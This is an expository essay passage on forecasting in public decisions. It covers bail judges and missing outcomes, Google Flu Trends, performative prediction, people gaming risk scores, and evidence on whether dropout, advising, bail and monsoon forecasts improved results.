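An analyst who doubts both assumptions can report the full range of answers consistent with the data. In New York, judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed court, or 11.2% of all defendants. If judges had also released the 26.4% who were jailed, the share missing court would have been between 11.2%, if none of them had missed court, and 37.6%, if all of them had. This range requires no assumption about how judges choose, but it is too wide to be very useful.

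Lenient judges narrow the range of possible outcomes because they leave fewer outcomes unseen. Suppose that judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of similar defendants see 8, 10.5 and 13 missed court dates per 100 cases. The most lenient judges' records alone show that releasing everyone would lead to between 13 and 23 missed dates per 100 cases. Extending the straight line through the three points gives 15.5. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used differences between New York judges in a similar way to estimate the average risk of Black and White defendants. They concluded that unequal treatment of equally risky defendants accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in release rates. Extending the line requires assuming that it stays straight. If the last 10% of defendants are much riskier than the rest, the line should bend sharply upwards,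 but the released defendants' records would not show it.

It may be better to collect the missing outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates a range for a model's worst errors and ranks additional outcomes by how much they would narrow that range relative to their cost. A lender could obtain these outcomes by accepting a few applicants it would normally reject. A court would have to release people it would normally jail, which is harder to justify.

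Ranges can also show whether judges make mistakes, even if the judges see things that the records omit. In a report on New York judges, UChicago Crime Lab (2024) defines a systematic prediction mistake as one that comes from misjudging the risk of a group of defendants, not from the judge's own preferences. Those preferences are unknown. For example, a judge may be deliberately lenient with young people. The economist Ashesh Rambachan developed a test that allows for both the unrecorded information and the unknown preferences.

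Suppose a judge hears two groups of defendants with the same age and charge, but only those in group A have missed court before. Of the group A defendants the judge releases, 45% miss court again. In group B, the judge jails 30 of every 100 defendants and releases the other 70, of whom 8%, or 5.6, miss court. A more lenient judge releases 95 of every 100 similar defendants, and 9.5 of them miss court. If all 100 were released, between 9.5 and 14.5 would miss court, depending on how many of the other five did. So between 3.9 and 8.9 of the 30 defendants the first judge jailed would have missed court, a rate of at most 30%.

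If a judge jails everyone above a certain level of risk, the people released cannot have an average risk of 45% while the people jailed have an average risk of 30% or less. Private information cannot explain such a pattern, because a judge who used it well would still have sorted people by risk. The test assumes that the judges hear similar cases and that the judge cares about past missed court dates only as a sign of risk. A judge who thought group A deserved more leniency for some other reason could still count as rational.

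Rambachan applied the test to the same New York records. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes an early version of the study, in which the decisions of at least 32% of judges were inconsistent with accurate predictions. The version published in 2024 lowered this to at least 20%. These are minimums because the test detects a mistake only when the ranges do not overlap. Judges who pass may still be misjudging risk, and the records cannot show how many are.

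## Do forecasts stay accurate once people act on them?

Even when a court or hospital has dealt with its missing outcomes and has a model that forecasts well, the model can become less accurate later, either because the world changes by itself or because people act on the forecast and change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates both with hospitals. As a population ages, a hospital sees different patients whether or not it has a model. But when a model flags patients who will probably be readmitted soon, staff follow up with them, and some of them never return.

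The usual answer to both problems is to refit the model to recent data. This works fairly well for the first problem, but in the second, the model's own forecasts have partly shaped the recent data.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began using search data to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Its estimates came out a week or two before the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

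To build Google Flu Trends, engineers tested 50 million search terms against only 1,152 data points from the CDC and kept the 45 that matched best. With so many candidates, some terms will match by chance or because they follow the seasons. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the engineers had to throw out terms about high-school basketball, which Americans play in winter. It calls the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". That version missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season.

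Google revised the model that year, but its estimates were later too high in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and more than double the CDC's figure early in 2013. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* adds that they put that winter's flu peak three weeks late. Google's average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from the CDC's earlier reports. Combining the two sources cut the error to 0.23.

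Lazer and colleagues doubt that alarming news stories explain the errors, because the errors lasted more than two years and the model had worked during earlier flu scares. They think changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. In 2011 Google began suggesting further searches, such as flu treatments, to people who looked up flu. In 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for words like "fever" and "cough". Both changes could have increased flu-related searches without any increase in flu.

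Kandula and Shaman think Google Flu Trends deserves a better reputation (*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, 2019). Critics judged it against the CDC's final figures, which nobody had at the time, and the CDC's first figures also differed from the final ones. Google's average squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures in ordinary seasons, but 33 times in 2012–13. Kandula and Shaman fitted a correction that used Google's estimates and the official figures for the previous three weeks. It cut Google's squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, making the estimates more accurate than the CDC's first figures.

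The correction works because official figures arrive within about a week, and because Google's estimate does not affect how the flu spreads. A school that forecasts dropout four years ahead would have to wait four years to discover a similar error.

### Can a published forecast come true?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasting was impossible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, he thought that any forecast with enough authority would change people's behavior and so falsify itself. He compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes heads for Dover, Moriarty will follow him there, so Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can foresee that too, and so on.

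Grunberg and Modigliani argued in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a forecaster can account for how people react to a forecast. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election forecasts in the same year. If R(p) is the outcome when a forecaster publishes the forecast p, the forecast comes true when R(p) = p.

Suppose that people are more likely to vote if they expect others to, so that turnout is

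R(p) = 0.4 + 0.5p

If the forecaster publishes 70%, turnout is 75%. But a forecast of 80% comes true, because 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8.

Now suppose that people think their vote matters less when many others are voting, so that turnout is

R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

Publishing 70% now produces a turnout of 38%, but a forecast of 50% comes true.

Such a forecast always exists if the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The outcome cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1. Morgenstern was therefore wrong to think that people's reactions alone make accurate forecasts impossible.

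Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty is making the private forecast, the one nobody publishes. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that their forecaster must also know how much the public will believe a published forecast. If people in the second example react only half as strongly, turnout is 0.8 − 0.3p. A published forecast of about 62% then comes true, while publishing 50% produces a turnout of 65%. R is a causal relation because it gives the result of publishing p. Records from elections without published forecasts contain no direct evidence about it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of trade under uncertainty and found that a correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

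Sometimes a forecast comes true only because somebody published it. If a trusted forecaster predicts a run on a sound bank, depositors may withdraw their money and the bank may fail. Palacio-Vera shows that when everyone copies what they expect others to do and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even if a correct private one is not.

Election polls may influence the votes they are used to forecast. In a survey experiment, *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* found that people were more likely to vote for a party when they learned it was gaining in the polls. It also found some evidence that people were less likely to vote for a party losing ground, and none that they rallied to the underdog. But survey answers are weaker evidence than actual votes.

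### Models that change their own data

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts because people act on it. Machine-learning researchers mostly ignored this problem until Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) described it in *Performative Prediction*. They call such predictions performative, a term from philosophy, where saying "I promise" is performative because it makes a promise instead of describing one. In their example, a bank charges a borrower more interest because its model forecasts a high risk of default, and the extra interest makes default more likely.

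Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the data that arise once people use it. Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the model's error on a case Z. Its performative risk is its average error on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ appears twice because the model makes the forecasts and also influences the data used to test them. Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed.

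Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stable models from optimal ones. A stable model is the best one for the data that result from its use, so refitting it on those data changes nothing. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. The two can differ, as the following version of their example shows with invented numbers.

A hypothetical school has two equal groups of pupils, A and B. If it forecast a 50% pass rate for everyone, 70% of group A and 30% of group B would pass. A forecast above 50% encourages pupils and one below 50% discourages them, which raises or lowers their group's pass rate by a quarter of the gap between the forecast and 50%. The forecast for B is always as far from 50% as the forecast for A, in the opposite direction.

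| Model | Forecast for A | A's actual pass rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the original pass rates | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model is off by 10 points for each group, yet it has the lowest average error because it pushes the groups further apart, which makes each pupil's result easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, in contrast to learning, in which a model adapts to data as they are. A school that judged models only by accuracy would choose this one, even though it lowers group B's pass rate from 30% to 20%.

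### When retraining settles

Forecasters usually cannot calculate a stable model in advance, so they keep refitting. In the turnout examples, they would publish each election's turnout as the forecast for the next one. With R(p) = 0.4 + 0.5p and a first forecast of 70%, turnout goes to 75%, 77.5% and 78.8%, and the gap from 80% halves each time. With R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p and the same first forecast, turnout goes from 38% to 57%, 46% and 53%, in shrinking swings that settle at 50%.

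Repeatedly updating a forecast to match the last outcome does not settle on a stable value if people react too strongly to each forecast. Suppose that turnout is 0.99 − 1.2p, where p is the forecast, though never below zero. A forecast of 45% would come true, but a forecaster who starts at 50% and updates this way will see turnouts of 39%, 52%, 36% and 55%. The swings grow until turnout alternates between zero and 99%.

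Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let ε measure how much the data change when the model changes slightly, γ how sharply the average error curves upwards around the best model, and β how strongly a change in the data pulls on the fit. Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

and each round reduces the remaining distance by at least a factor of εβ/γ. In the turnout examples with squared error, γ and β can both be taken as 1, and ε is 0.5, 0.6 and 1.2. If a condition of the theorem fails, retraining may never settle.

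*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that adding a penalty for large forecasts can make retraining settle even when people react strongly to forecasts. It studies outcomes that are the sum of a part independent of the forecast, the "stable signal", and a multiple of the forecast, as in the turnout rules. In the last example, a penalty that halves each new forecast makes retraining settle at 31%. That forecast is wrong, because publishing it would give a turnout of 62%.

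But Hardt also shows how to find a forecast that will come true after two rounds. When the forecast fell from 50% to 39%, turnout rose from 39% to 52.2%. Turnout rose by 1.2 points for each point taken off the forecast, so the forecaster can calculate that a forecast of 45% will come true. This works only if turnout changes by the same amount for each point of the forecast, and if people react the same way from one election to the next.

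### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

The argument of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon fails if people's response changes abruptly at some forecast value. Suppose a head teacher assigns a tutor to a struggling pupil only if the forecast risk of failure is above 50%. As before, the risk is 60% without a tutor and 40% with one. Any forecast above 50% gets the pupil a tutor, which lowers the risk to 40%, and any forecast of 50% or below leaves the risk at 60%, so no forecast can be accurate.

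Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing forecasts partly at random. Suppose the model gives half of these pupils a forecast of 50% and the other half 50.1%. The first half get no tutor and 60% fail, while the second half get tutors and 40% fail. Overall, 50% fail and the average forecast is 50.05%. Forecasts are calibrated when outcomes occur about as often as forecast, and these are calibrated if the two nearly equal forecasts are grouped together.

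His theorem covers any outcome within fixed limits, however abruptly people react to the forecast. One suitable algorithm works through cases one at a time. For each forecast it could make, it adds up its past errors, giving more weight to cases with a similar person and a similar forecast. It chooses a forecast for which these errors cancel out, or forecasts 0 or 1 if there is none. After n cases, the final model makes each forecast by picking one of the n earlier forecasting rules at random. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, about as fast as when forecasts don't affect outcomes.

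Calibrated forecasts are therefore always available, but Perdomo shows that they can be useless. In his example, an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 50%, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. A model that randomly forecasts either 50% or slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated. But the event then happens about half the time whichever forecast the model makes, so the forecasts explain none of the variation. Their average squared error is 0.25, about the highest that any forecast would produce here.

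A forecast of 0 does far better, because the event then happens only 1% of the time and the average squared error is 0.01. A forecast of 1 does equally well, because the event then happens 99% of the time. If the event is dropping out of school, the first forecast leads to almost no students dropping out and the second to almost all of them doing so, yet a school that judged forecasts only by their accuracy would have no reason to prefer the first.

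### Models that stay accurate because they do harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes this danger in medicine. As an invented example, suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. Treatment raises one-year survival from 5% to 30% in the first group and from 55% to 60% in the second.

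A model fitted to these treated patients correctly forecasts survival rates of 30% and 60%. The hospital decides that treatment is not worthwhile for anyone with a forecast below 50%, and stops treating the first group, even though those patients gained most from treatment. Survival in that group falls to 5%, so 25 more patients die.

But the model now appears to be better at telling the groups apart. Given one patient who survived and one who died, it ranked the survivor as the better prospect 65% of the time before the change and 81% of the time after it, counting ties as half. A calibration check would reveal that the model forecast 30% survival for a group in which only 5% survived. If the hospital then refitted the model, it would forecast 5% and 60% for the two groups, and both figures would be right. The refitted model would be stable in Perdomo's sense, and the harm would no longer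 show up as a forecasting error.

Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar case in which doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model forecasts death. In their example of hospital readmission, acting on the forecast instead makes it look wrong. If a model forecasts a 30% risk and follow-up visits halve it, the model will seem to have overstated the risk by a factor of two, even though it prompted the help the hospital wanted to give.

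Van Amsterdam and colleagues also point out that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it, it has not changed anything. Among patients given a 30% chance of survival, 30% survived before the hospital adopted the model and 30% still do. A model that has no effect can therefore score better on calibration, the standard test of a forecast, than one that saves lives.

One way to keep a forecast accurate once people act on it is to forecast the risk under a stated action, as for pneumonia patients with asthma. That risk stays the same however the hospital uses the forecast.

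### Gaming the score

People may also change their behaviour to get a better score. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that forecasts pupils' success partly from the number of books at home. If a university used it for admissions, families could buy books that nobody reads, and people applying for loans might likewise change their payment patterns to look safer than they are. Kehrenberg and colleagues think a bank could allow for the effect of its interest rates by forecasting the risk of default at each rate, but that this kind of gaming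 is harder to deal with because it undoes the patterns the model learned.

Performative prediction is broader than gaming because it can happen without anyone cheating. If a navigation service sends thousands of drivers leaving a concert down the same quiet road, the road will soon be jammed.

Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight ran a field experiment in Kenya on how people game algorithms. They gave people an app that recorded how they used their phones, then paid them according to how an algorithm classified their phone use. The researchers estimated how hard it was for people to change each habit and built a rule that relied less on habits that were easy to fake. It performed better than a standard machine-learning rule. The experiment suggests that a forecaster can anticipate some gaming, but doing so required experimental evidence about how people respond to incentives,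 which ordinary records do not provide.

### Are causal predictors safer?

Families who buy books just to raise an algorithm's forecast of their children's exam results will not change the results themselves. Hiring a good tutor may improve the results, and a forecast based on tutoring could remain accurate. This suggests building forecasts only from the causes of an outcome.

In 2016 the statisticians Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen gave a precise form to this idea, which is essentially the invariance that Haavelmo wanted. If a model includes all the direct causes of an outcome, the relation between those causes and the outcome stays the same when something changes variables other than the outcome, provided nothing changes how the outcome comes about. To search for causes with their method, a researcher collects data from several settings, finds the sets of variables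 whose relation to the outcome is the same in every setting, and keeps the variables that appear in all of those sets.

But an invariant forecast can be inaccurate. Suppose a pupil's exam score is the sum of teaching, which the school records, and ability, which it does not, each with a variance of 1. Last year's mark equals ability plus an error with a variance of 0.25, so it is a good sign of ability, though it does not cause the exam score. A forecast from teaching alone has an error variance of 1 in any school. The best forecast from both teaching and the mark adds 0.8 times the mark and has an error variance of 0.2.

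In another region, teachers mark less carefully and the mark's error variance is 1. The forecast that uses the mark then has an error variance of 0.04 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.68. This is more than three times as high as before, but still lower than the causal forecast's. The causal forecast is more accurate only if the mark's error variance is above 1.5, as it might be if parents started paying for better marks.

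In 2024, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt compared the two approaches using real data from 16 forecasting tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained models in one setting and tested them in another. On every task, models that used all the variables were more accurate than models that used only causal ones, in both the original and new settings. Their accuracy also fell no more between settings than that of the causal models. Methods designed to find causes automatically, or to make use of them, did not change the result.

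This is strong evidence against dropping useful predictors merely because they are not causes. But the new settings were other regions or other kinds of people, not people trying to manipulate their scores, so Nastl and Hardt's findings are less informative about performative prediction and gaming, where the case for causal predictors is strongest. Their causal models also depended on which causes the surveys happened to record. A forecaster worried about gaming could still use every variable except those people can easily fake.

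Causal predictors offer less protection when the forecast affects the outcome. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) consider an outcome that equals some function of a person's characteristics plus α times the forecast. Even if every characteristic is a cause of the outcome, its relation to the outcome shifts whenever a new model makes different forecasts. For squared error, the loss from ignoring this shift is α² times the average squared gap between the new and old forecasts. If α is 0.5 and the forecasts typically differ by 20 points, the new model will typically be off by 10 points for this reason alone.

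They propose treating the old forecast as another cause of the outcome and estimating its effect. As with other past decisions, this is generally impossible if the old model always gave the same forecast to people with the same characteristics. It can be possible if the old model included some randomness, or if its forecasts were rounded. If a school sorts pupils into "high risk" and "low risk", for example, pupils just above and just below the line are nearly alike but receive different forecasts, much like Israeli schools with 40 and 41 pupils in a year group. All of these methods require a record of the forecasts the organisation issued.

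## Have accurate forecasts improved results where they were used?

Schools in Wisconsin can look up a forecast that labels each pupil in the four years before high school as at low, moderate or high risk of not graduating on time. Researchers can find out whether the labels helped pupils by comparing those just on either side of a cut-off between labels.

### A dropout warning system in Wisconsin

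Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. Its models use more than 40 facts about each pupil, such as test scores, race, family income and school size, to estimate the pupil's chance of graduating on time. The state advises counsellors to help high-risk pupils first but does not require it. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 pupils from their eighth-grade forecast to the end of high school.

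The forecasts sorted pupils well by risk. About 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. The forecasts worked less well across racial groups. Among pupils who really had an 80% chance of graduating, the typical forecast was about 35% for White pupils and about 60% for other pupils, so a school that started with the lowest forecasts would reach the White pupils first.

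To test whether the labels affected graduation, Perdomo and colleagues compared 1,888 pupils very close to the line between moderate and high risk. The high-risk label appeared to raise the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from −2.0 to 11.6. At the line between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. A gain of nearly five points would be impressive, about the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also consistent with no gain.

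The comparison covers only pupils near the cut-offs, most of whom were going to graduate anyway, so it can't show what the label did for pupils at much higher risk of not graduating. Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere are not much more encouraging. One, in 73 Midwestern schools with about 38,000 pupils, found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no change in suspensions or low grades. Another, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Neither ran long enough to follow most pupils to graduation.

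Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed forecasts for individual pupils. They trained one model on all the available data about each pupil and another only on facts about the school and district, such as budgets, average maths scores and local incomes. In a test on about 40,000 pupils, 61% of those the full model ranked in the riskiest 11% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the school-level model.

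They argue that this difference hardly matters. Suppose that help raises anyone's chance of graduating by five points, as long as that chance is well below 95%. Both groups meet that condition, so helping either one produces the same number of extra graduates. The school-level model is also cheaper, and it points to remedies such as smaller classes, which a school cannot give to one pupil at a time. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach was "much more actionable".

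The conclusion assumes that everyone gains five points. If help instead prevented one dropout in eight, it would prevent about 49 of the 390 likely dropouts among 1,000 pupils chosen by the full model, and 40 of the 320 among 1,000 chosen by the school-level model. Individual forecasts would then prevent about a fifth more dropouts. School-level targeting also misses struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of the test pupils were not flagged by the school-level model even though the full model put their chance of graduating below 90%.

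Wisconsin suits school-level targeting because its districts are so unequal. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites a theoretical model in which choosing individuals beats choosing whole groups only when inequality between the groups is low and the budget is high. For eviction prevention, by contrast, *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which outreach to individually chosen tenants did substantially better than outreach by neighbourhood.

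### Advisers at Georgia State

Wisconsin gave schools a list and left them to provide the help, whereas a trial of student advising that began in 2016 provided the help as well. The trial, Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), randomly assigned more than 10,000 students who had low incomes or were the first in their family to attend college, at eleven American public universities. Half received only the usual advice. The others also had a dedicated adviser who planned their degree with them and contacted them when a computer system raised an alert.

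*MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports that after six years, the graduation rate across all 11 universities was 70% both for students with a MAAPS adviser and for those without one. At Georgia State University, which led the project, 68% of the 488 students with a MAAPS adviser graduated, compared with 61% of the 476 without one. Defenders of predictive systems often cite this seven-point gain, but at the other ten universities the graduation rate was about a point lower for students with a MAAPS adviser.

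Luck might explain the Georgia State result. If the programme did nothing anywhere, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one of the 11 universities showed a difference as striking as this one. But Georgia State had pioneered this kind of advising and ran the programme for six years, while the others stopped after three and some never managed to offer every part of it. Almost all of Georgia State's gain came from Black students, whose graduation rate rose from 55% to 70% and who had received more advising than other students in the programme.

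Even if the gain is real, the forecasts may have contributed little to it. Most MAAPS advisers started with 150 students or fewer, far fewer than ordinary advisers had, and nobody tested small caseloads without the alerts. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) examined the records of 5,269 meetings between the five Georgia State advisers and their students. They found five kinds of action that were related to a student's later results even after accounting for everything an algorithm could have known. These made up about two-thirds of the advisers' actions. The advisers' notes often mentioned money problems, family circumstances and career plans.

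This suggests, but does not prove, that the advisers were using information that no forecast contained, because an action that worked equally well for every student would pass the same test. Schechtman and colleagues accept that the test is necessary but not sufficient. They warn that a university can copy software to another campus at little cost, but not good advisers.

### Judges who went their own way

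An adviser who has information the forecast lacks may improve on it. Judges also depart from forecasts, but it is harder to tell whether they are right to. A 2011 Kentucky law made a risk score a mandatory part of the bail decision. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of defendants released without money bail soon rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016.

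Those figures come from a 2018 study of more than a million cases by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson. She found that the number of people who got out of jail rose only slightly, because a judge can waive bail for people who would have paid it anyway. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose slightly. She attributes the fading effect to judges returning to their old habits. But a recommendation can influence a judge in a particular case. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) cites later research by Alex Albright, who found that the recommendations raised release rates in Kentucky by 15 percentage points.

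Virginia used risk scores in sentencing people convicted of serious crimes. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the scores, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. An earlier version, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), gives part of the reason. Young offenders are the most likely to reoffend, so youth raises the score, but judges considered young people less to blame and so kept giving them shorter sentences.

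A criminal sentence serves several purposes and the score measures only one of them, so the judges' departures from it should not be counted as bad forecasting. In the umbrella formula, the state had assumed a payoff that its judges did not share. Other departures look less principled. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, reports that they cited the scores selectively to justify punitive conditions for defendants awaiting trial.

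Some places had better results after they began using forecasts, but other changes may explain the improvement. New Jersey's jails held far fewer people awaiting trial after the state introduced risk scores in 2017, but the state was also moving away from money bail. Liu and colleagues point out that risk scores are often introduced alongside other reforms, which makes it hard to tell which change caused the improvement.

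Forecasting effects instead of risks does not stop people from ignoring the advice. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly chosen employment caseworkers could use a tool that recommended the job programme with the largest estimated effect for each client. Critics of risk scores ask for this kind of forecast, but the caseworkers mostly ignored the recommendations.

### Rain, and farmers who could plan for it

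Farmers have stronger reasons to use a good forecast, because the results affect them directly. In much of India, farmers have to decide what to plant, and how much to spend on seed and fertiliser, before they know when the monsoon will arrive. In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024), Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and colleagues tested a forecast of the monsoon's arrival. They randomly assigned 250 villages in the state of Telangana to receive the forecast well in advance, an offer of insurance tied to the weather, or neither.

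Farmers who learned the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land and spent less on some supplies, while those who learned the rains would come earlier spent more. The insurance also encouraged farmers to invest, but it gave them no information about which kind of season to prepare for.

Using monsoon forecasts for planting decisions is an umbrella case, because planting cannot change when the monsoon arrives and farmers know from experience what each crop needs. Researchers still had to run a trial to find out whether farmers would believe the forecasts and act on them, which is a causal question about the forecast service.

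In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted monsoon forecasts made with AI weather models to about 38 million farmers. At that scale, the comparison with carrying an umbrella may hold less well. The forecasts won't affect the rain, but they may affect crop prices if millions of farmers switch crops together, and a trial in 250 villages would not detect this.

### Better forecasts or more places?

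A text message costs almost nothing to send to one more farmer. Tutors and advisers are scarce, so a school with money to spend has to choose between improving its forecast and hiring more of them. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two with what he calls the prediction-access ratio:

ratio = gain from serving slightly more people ÷ gain from slightly better forecasts

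In his simplest model, the amount that each person would gain from help follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. Let α be the share of people the programme can serve. Let γ be the correlation between the forecast gain and the true gain, so that γ² is the share of the variation that the forecast explains. If the programme serves the people with the highest forecasts, the total gain per head of population is

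αμ + γσφ(z)

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve that cuts off the top α, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. The first term is what a lottery for places would achieve, and the second is what the forecast adds.

A hypothetical school district has 10,000 pupils and 500 places for extra lessons. The lessons raise exam scores by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and the district's forecasts have a correlation of 0.4 with the true gains.

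| How the district chooses | Places | γ | Total points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| By lottery | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Present forecast | 500 | 0.4 | 2,650 |
| Better forecast | 500 | 0.5 | 3,063 |
| Present forecast, more places | 600 | 0.4 | 3,106 |

Using a forecast lets the district do as well with 500 places as it would with 1,325 places assigned by lottery. But raising γ from 0.4 to 0.5, which would be a big improvement in social forecasting, would help slightly less than adding 100 places.

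Perdomo's ratio compares the gain from expanding access with the gain from an equal-sized increase in γ. One more percentage point of access, or 100 places, adds about 456 points, while raising γ by 0.01 adds about 41, so the ratio is about 11. It would be only about 1.5 if the district could serve 40% of its pupils, so adding places has a greater relative advantage when places are scarce. The two steps are equal only in numerical size, however, so the ratio means little until their costs are included. If each place costs 1,000, the district should pay to raise γ from 0.4 to 0.5 only if that costs less than about 90,000, the price of the roughly 90 extra places that would add as many points.

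The model favors forecasts by assuming that they predict each person's gain. A school's risk score instead predicts dropout. If risk is unrelated to gain, γ is zero however accurate the score is, and the district gains the same 1,000 points as under the lottery. The model also favors expansion by assuming that the new places are as good as the old ones, which was not true of California's smaller classes. Perdomo excludes cases where the "help" may do harm, such as invasive medical tests.

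Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, consider agencies that want to reach the worst-off people, regardless of who would gain most from help. They measure success by the share of these people that an agency finds. They trained a model on German jobseekers' records from 2010 and 2011, then used it to forecast how long people who lost their jobs in 2015 would be out of work. The model explained 15% of the variation in time out of work.

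About 15% of unemployment spells lasted longer than a year. If the employment service interviewed the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells, it would find 28% of these long spells. If it interviewed 25%, it would find 56%, and to find three-quarters it would have to interview around 40%. A simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper did only 1% to 8% worse than the full model.

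Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues conclude that better forecasts matter most when an agency can forecast almost nothing or can already forecast almost perfectly. Most real systems are in between, where a small increase in capacity usually finds more people than an equal increase in accuracy. Their measure doesn't show whether those people are helped, though, because interviewing someone whom no programme can get back to work counts as a full success. Their 2026 paper no longer relies on bell curves and lets agencies do the calculation with their own data, including for changes such as larger cash payments. They applied this method to German employment services and Ethiopian cash transfers, and found that the best investment depended on each programme's current position.

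### Do algorithms pay for themselves?

Ludwig and colleagues are much more optimistic about forecasts. They judge algorithms by a standard measure in public economics, the marginal value of public funds:

value to the people affected ÷ (cost of the policy − money it saves the government)

Economists can judge a policy by the ratio of its benefits to its net cost to the government. They set this ratio to infinity when the policy leaves people better off and saves the government more than it costs. Ludwig and colleagues calculate the ratio for algorithms that advise on bail, college courses, medical tests and workplace safety inspections, and get infinity in all four cases. This doesn't show that the benefits are large, because an algorithm that helped one person slightly and saved the government a dollar more than it cost would also have an infinite ratio.

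Their main example is bail in New York. They start from the simulation in which an algorithm could cut jailing by about 40% without more crime, and cautiously assume that judges who get the algorithm's advice would achieve a quarter of that reduction. With 20,000 cases a year and half of the defendants jailed, 1,000 fewer people would be jailed each year. An average stay lasts 115 days and costs about $1,500 a day, but they assume the city would save only a fifth of this, or $34,500 a stay and $34.5 million a year.

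The algorithm likely pays for itself even if the cost estimates are far off. If it cost $1 million a year to run, 29 fewer jail stays a year would cover that. If each avoided stay saved only a tenth of the estimate, which is possible because the number of jail staff hardly fell as the jail emptied, 290 fewer stays a year would cover it.

The assumption that crime would not rise is weaker. It comes from the simulation, which relied on guesses about how defendants whom judges had jailed would have behaved if released. In Kentucky, missed court dates rose when judges released more people. A research centre that Ludwig runs has built a real version of the New York algorithm. On the same recent cases, it recommends releasing about 84% of Black defendants, compared with 32% for the tool it replaced. But when the paper appeared in 2024, the formal evaluation of what judges did with these recommendations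 was still under way.

The evidence on college courses is stronger because it comes from a trial. Peter Bergman and colleagues randomly assigned new students at seven community colleges to be placed in remedial or college-level courses by either the usual test or an algorithm that forecast whether they would pass. The algorithm placed more students directly in college-level courses without lowering pass rates. Overrides caused little trouble, unlike with bail scores, because the colleges built the algorithm into their placement process.

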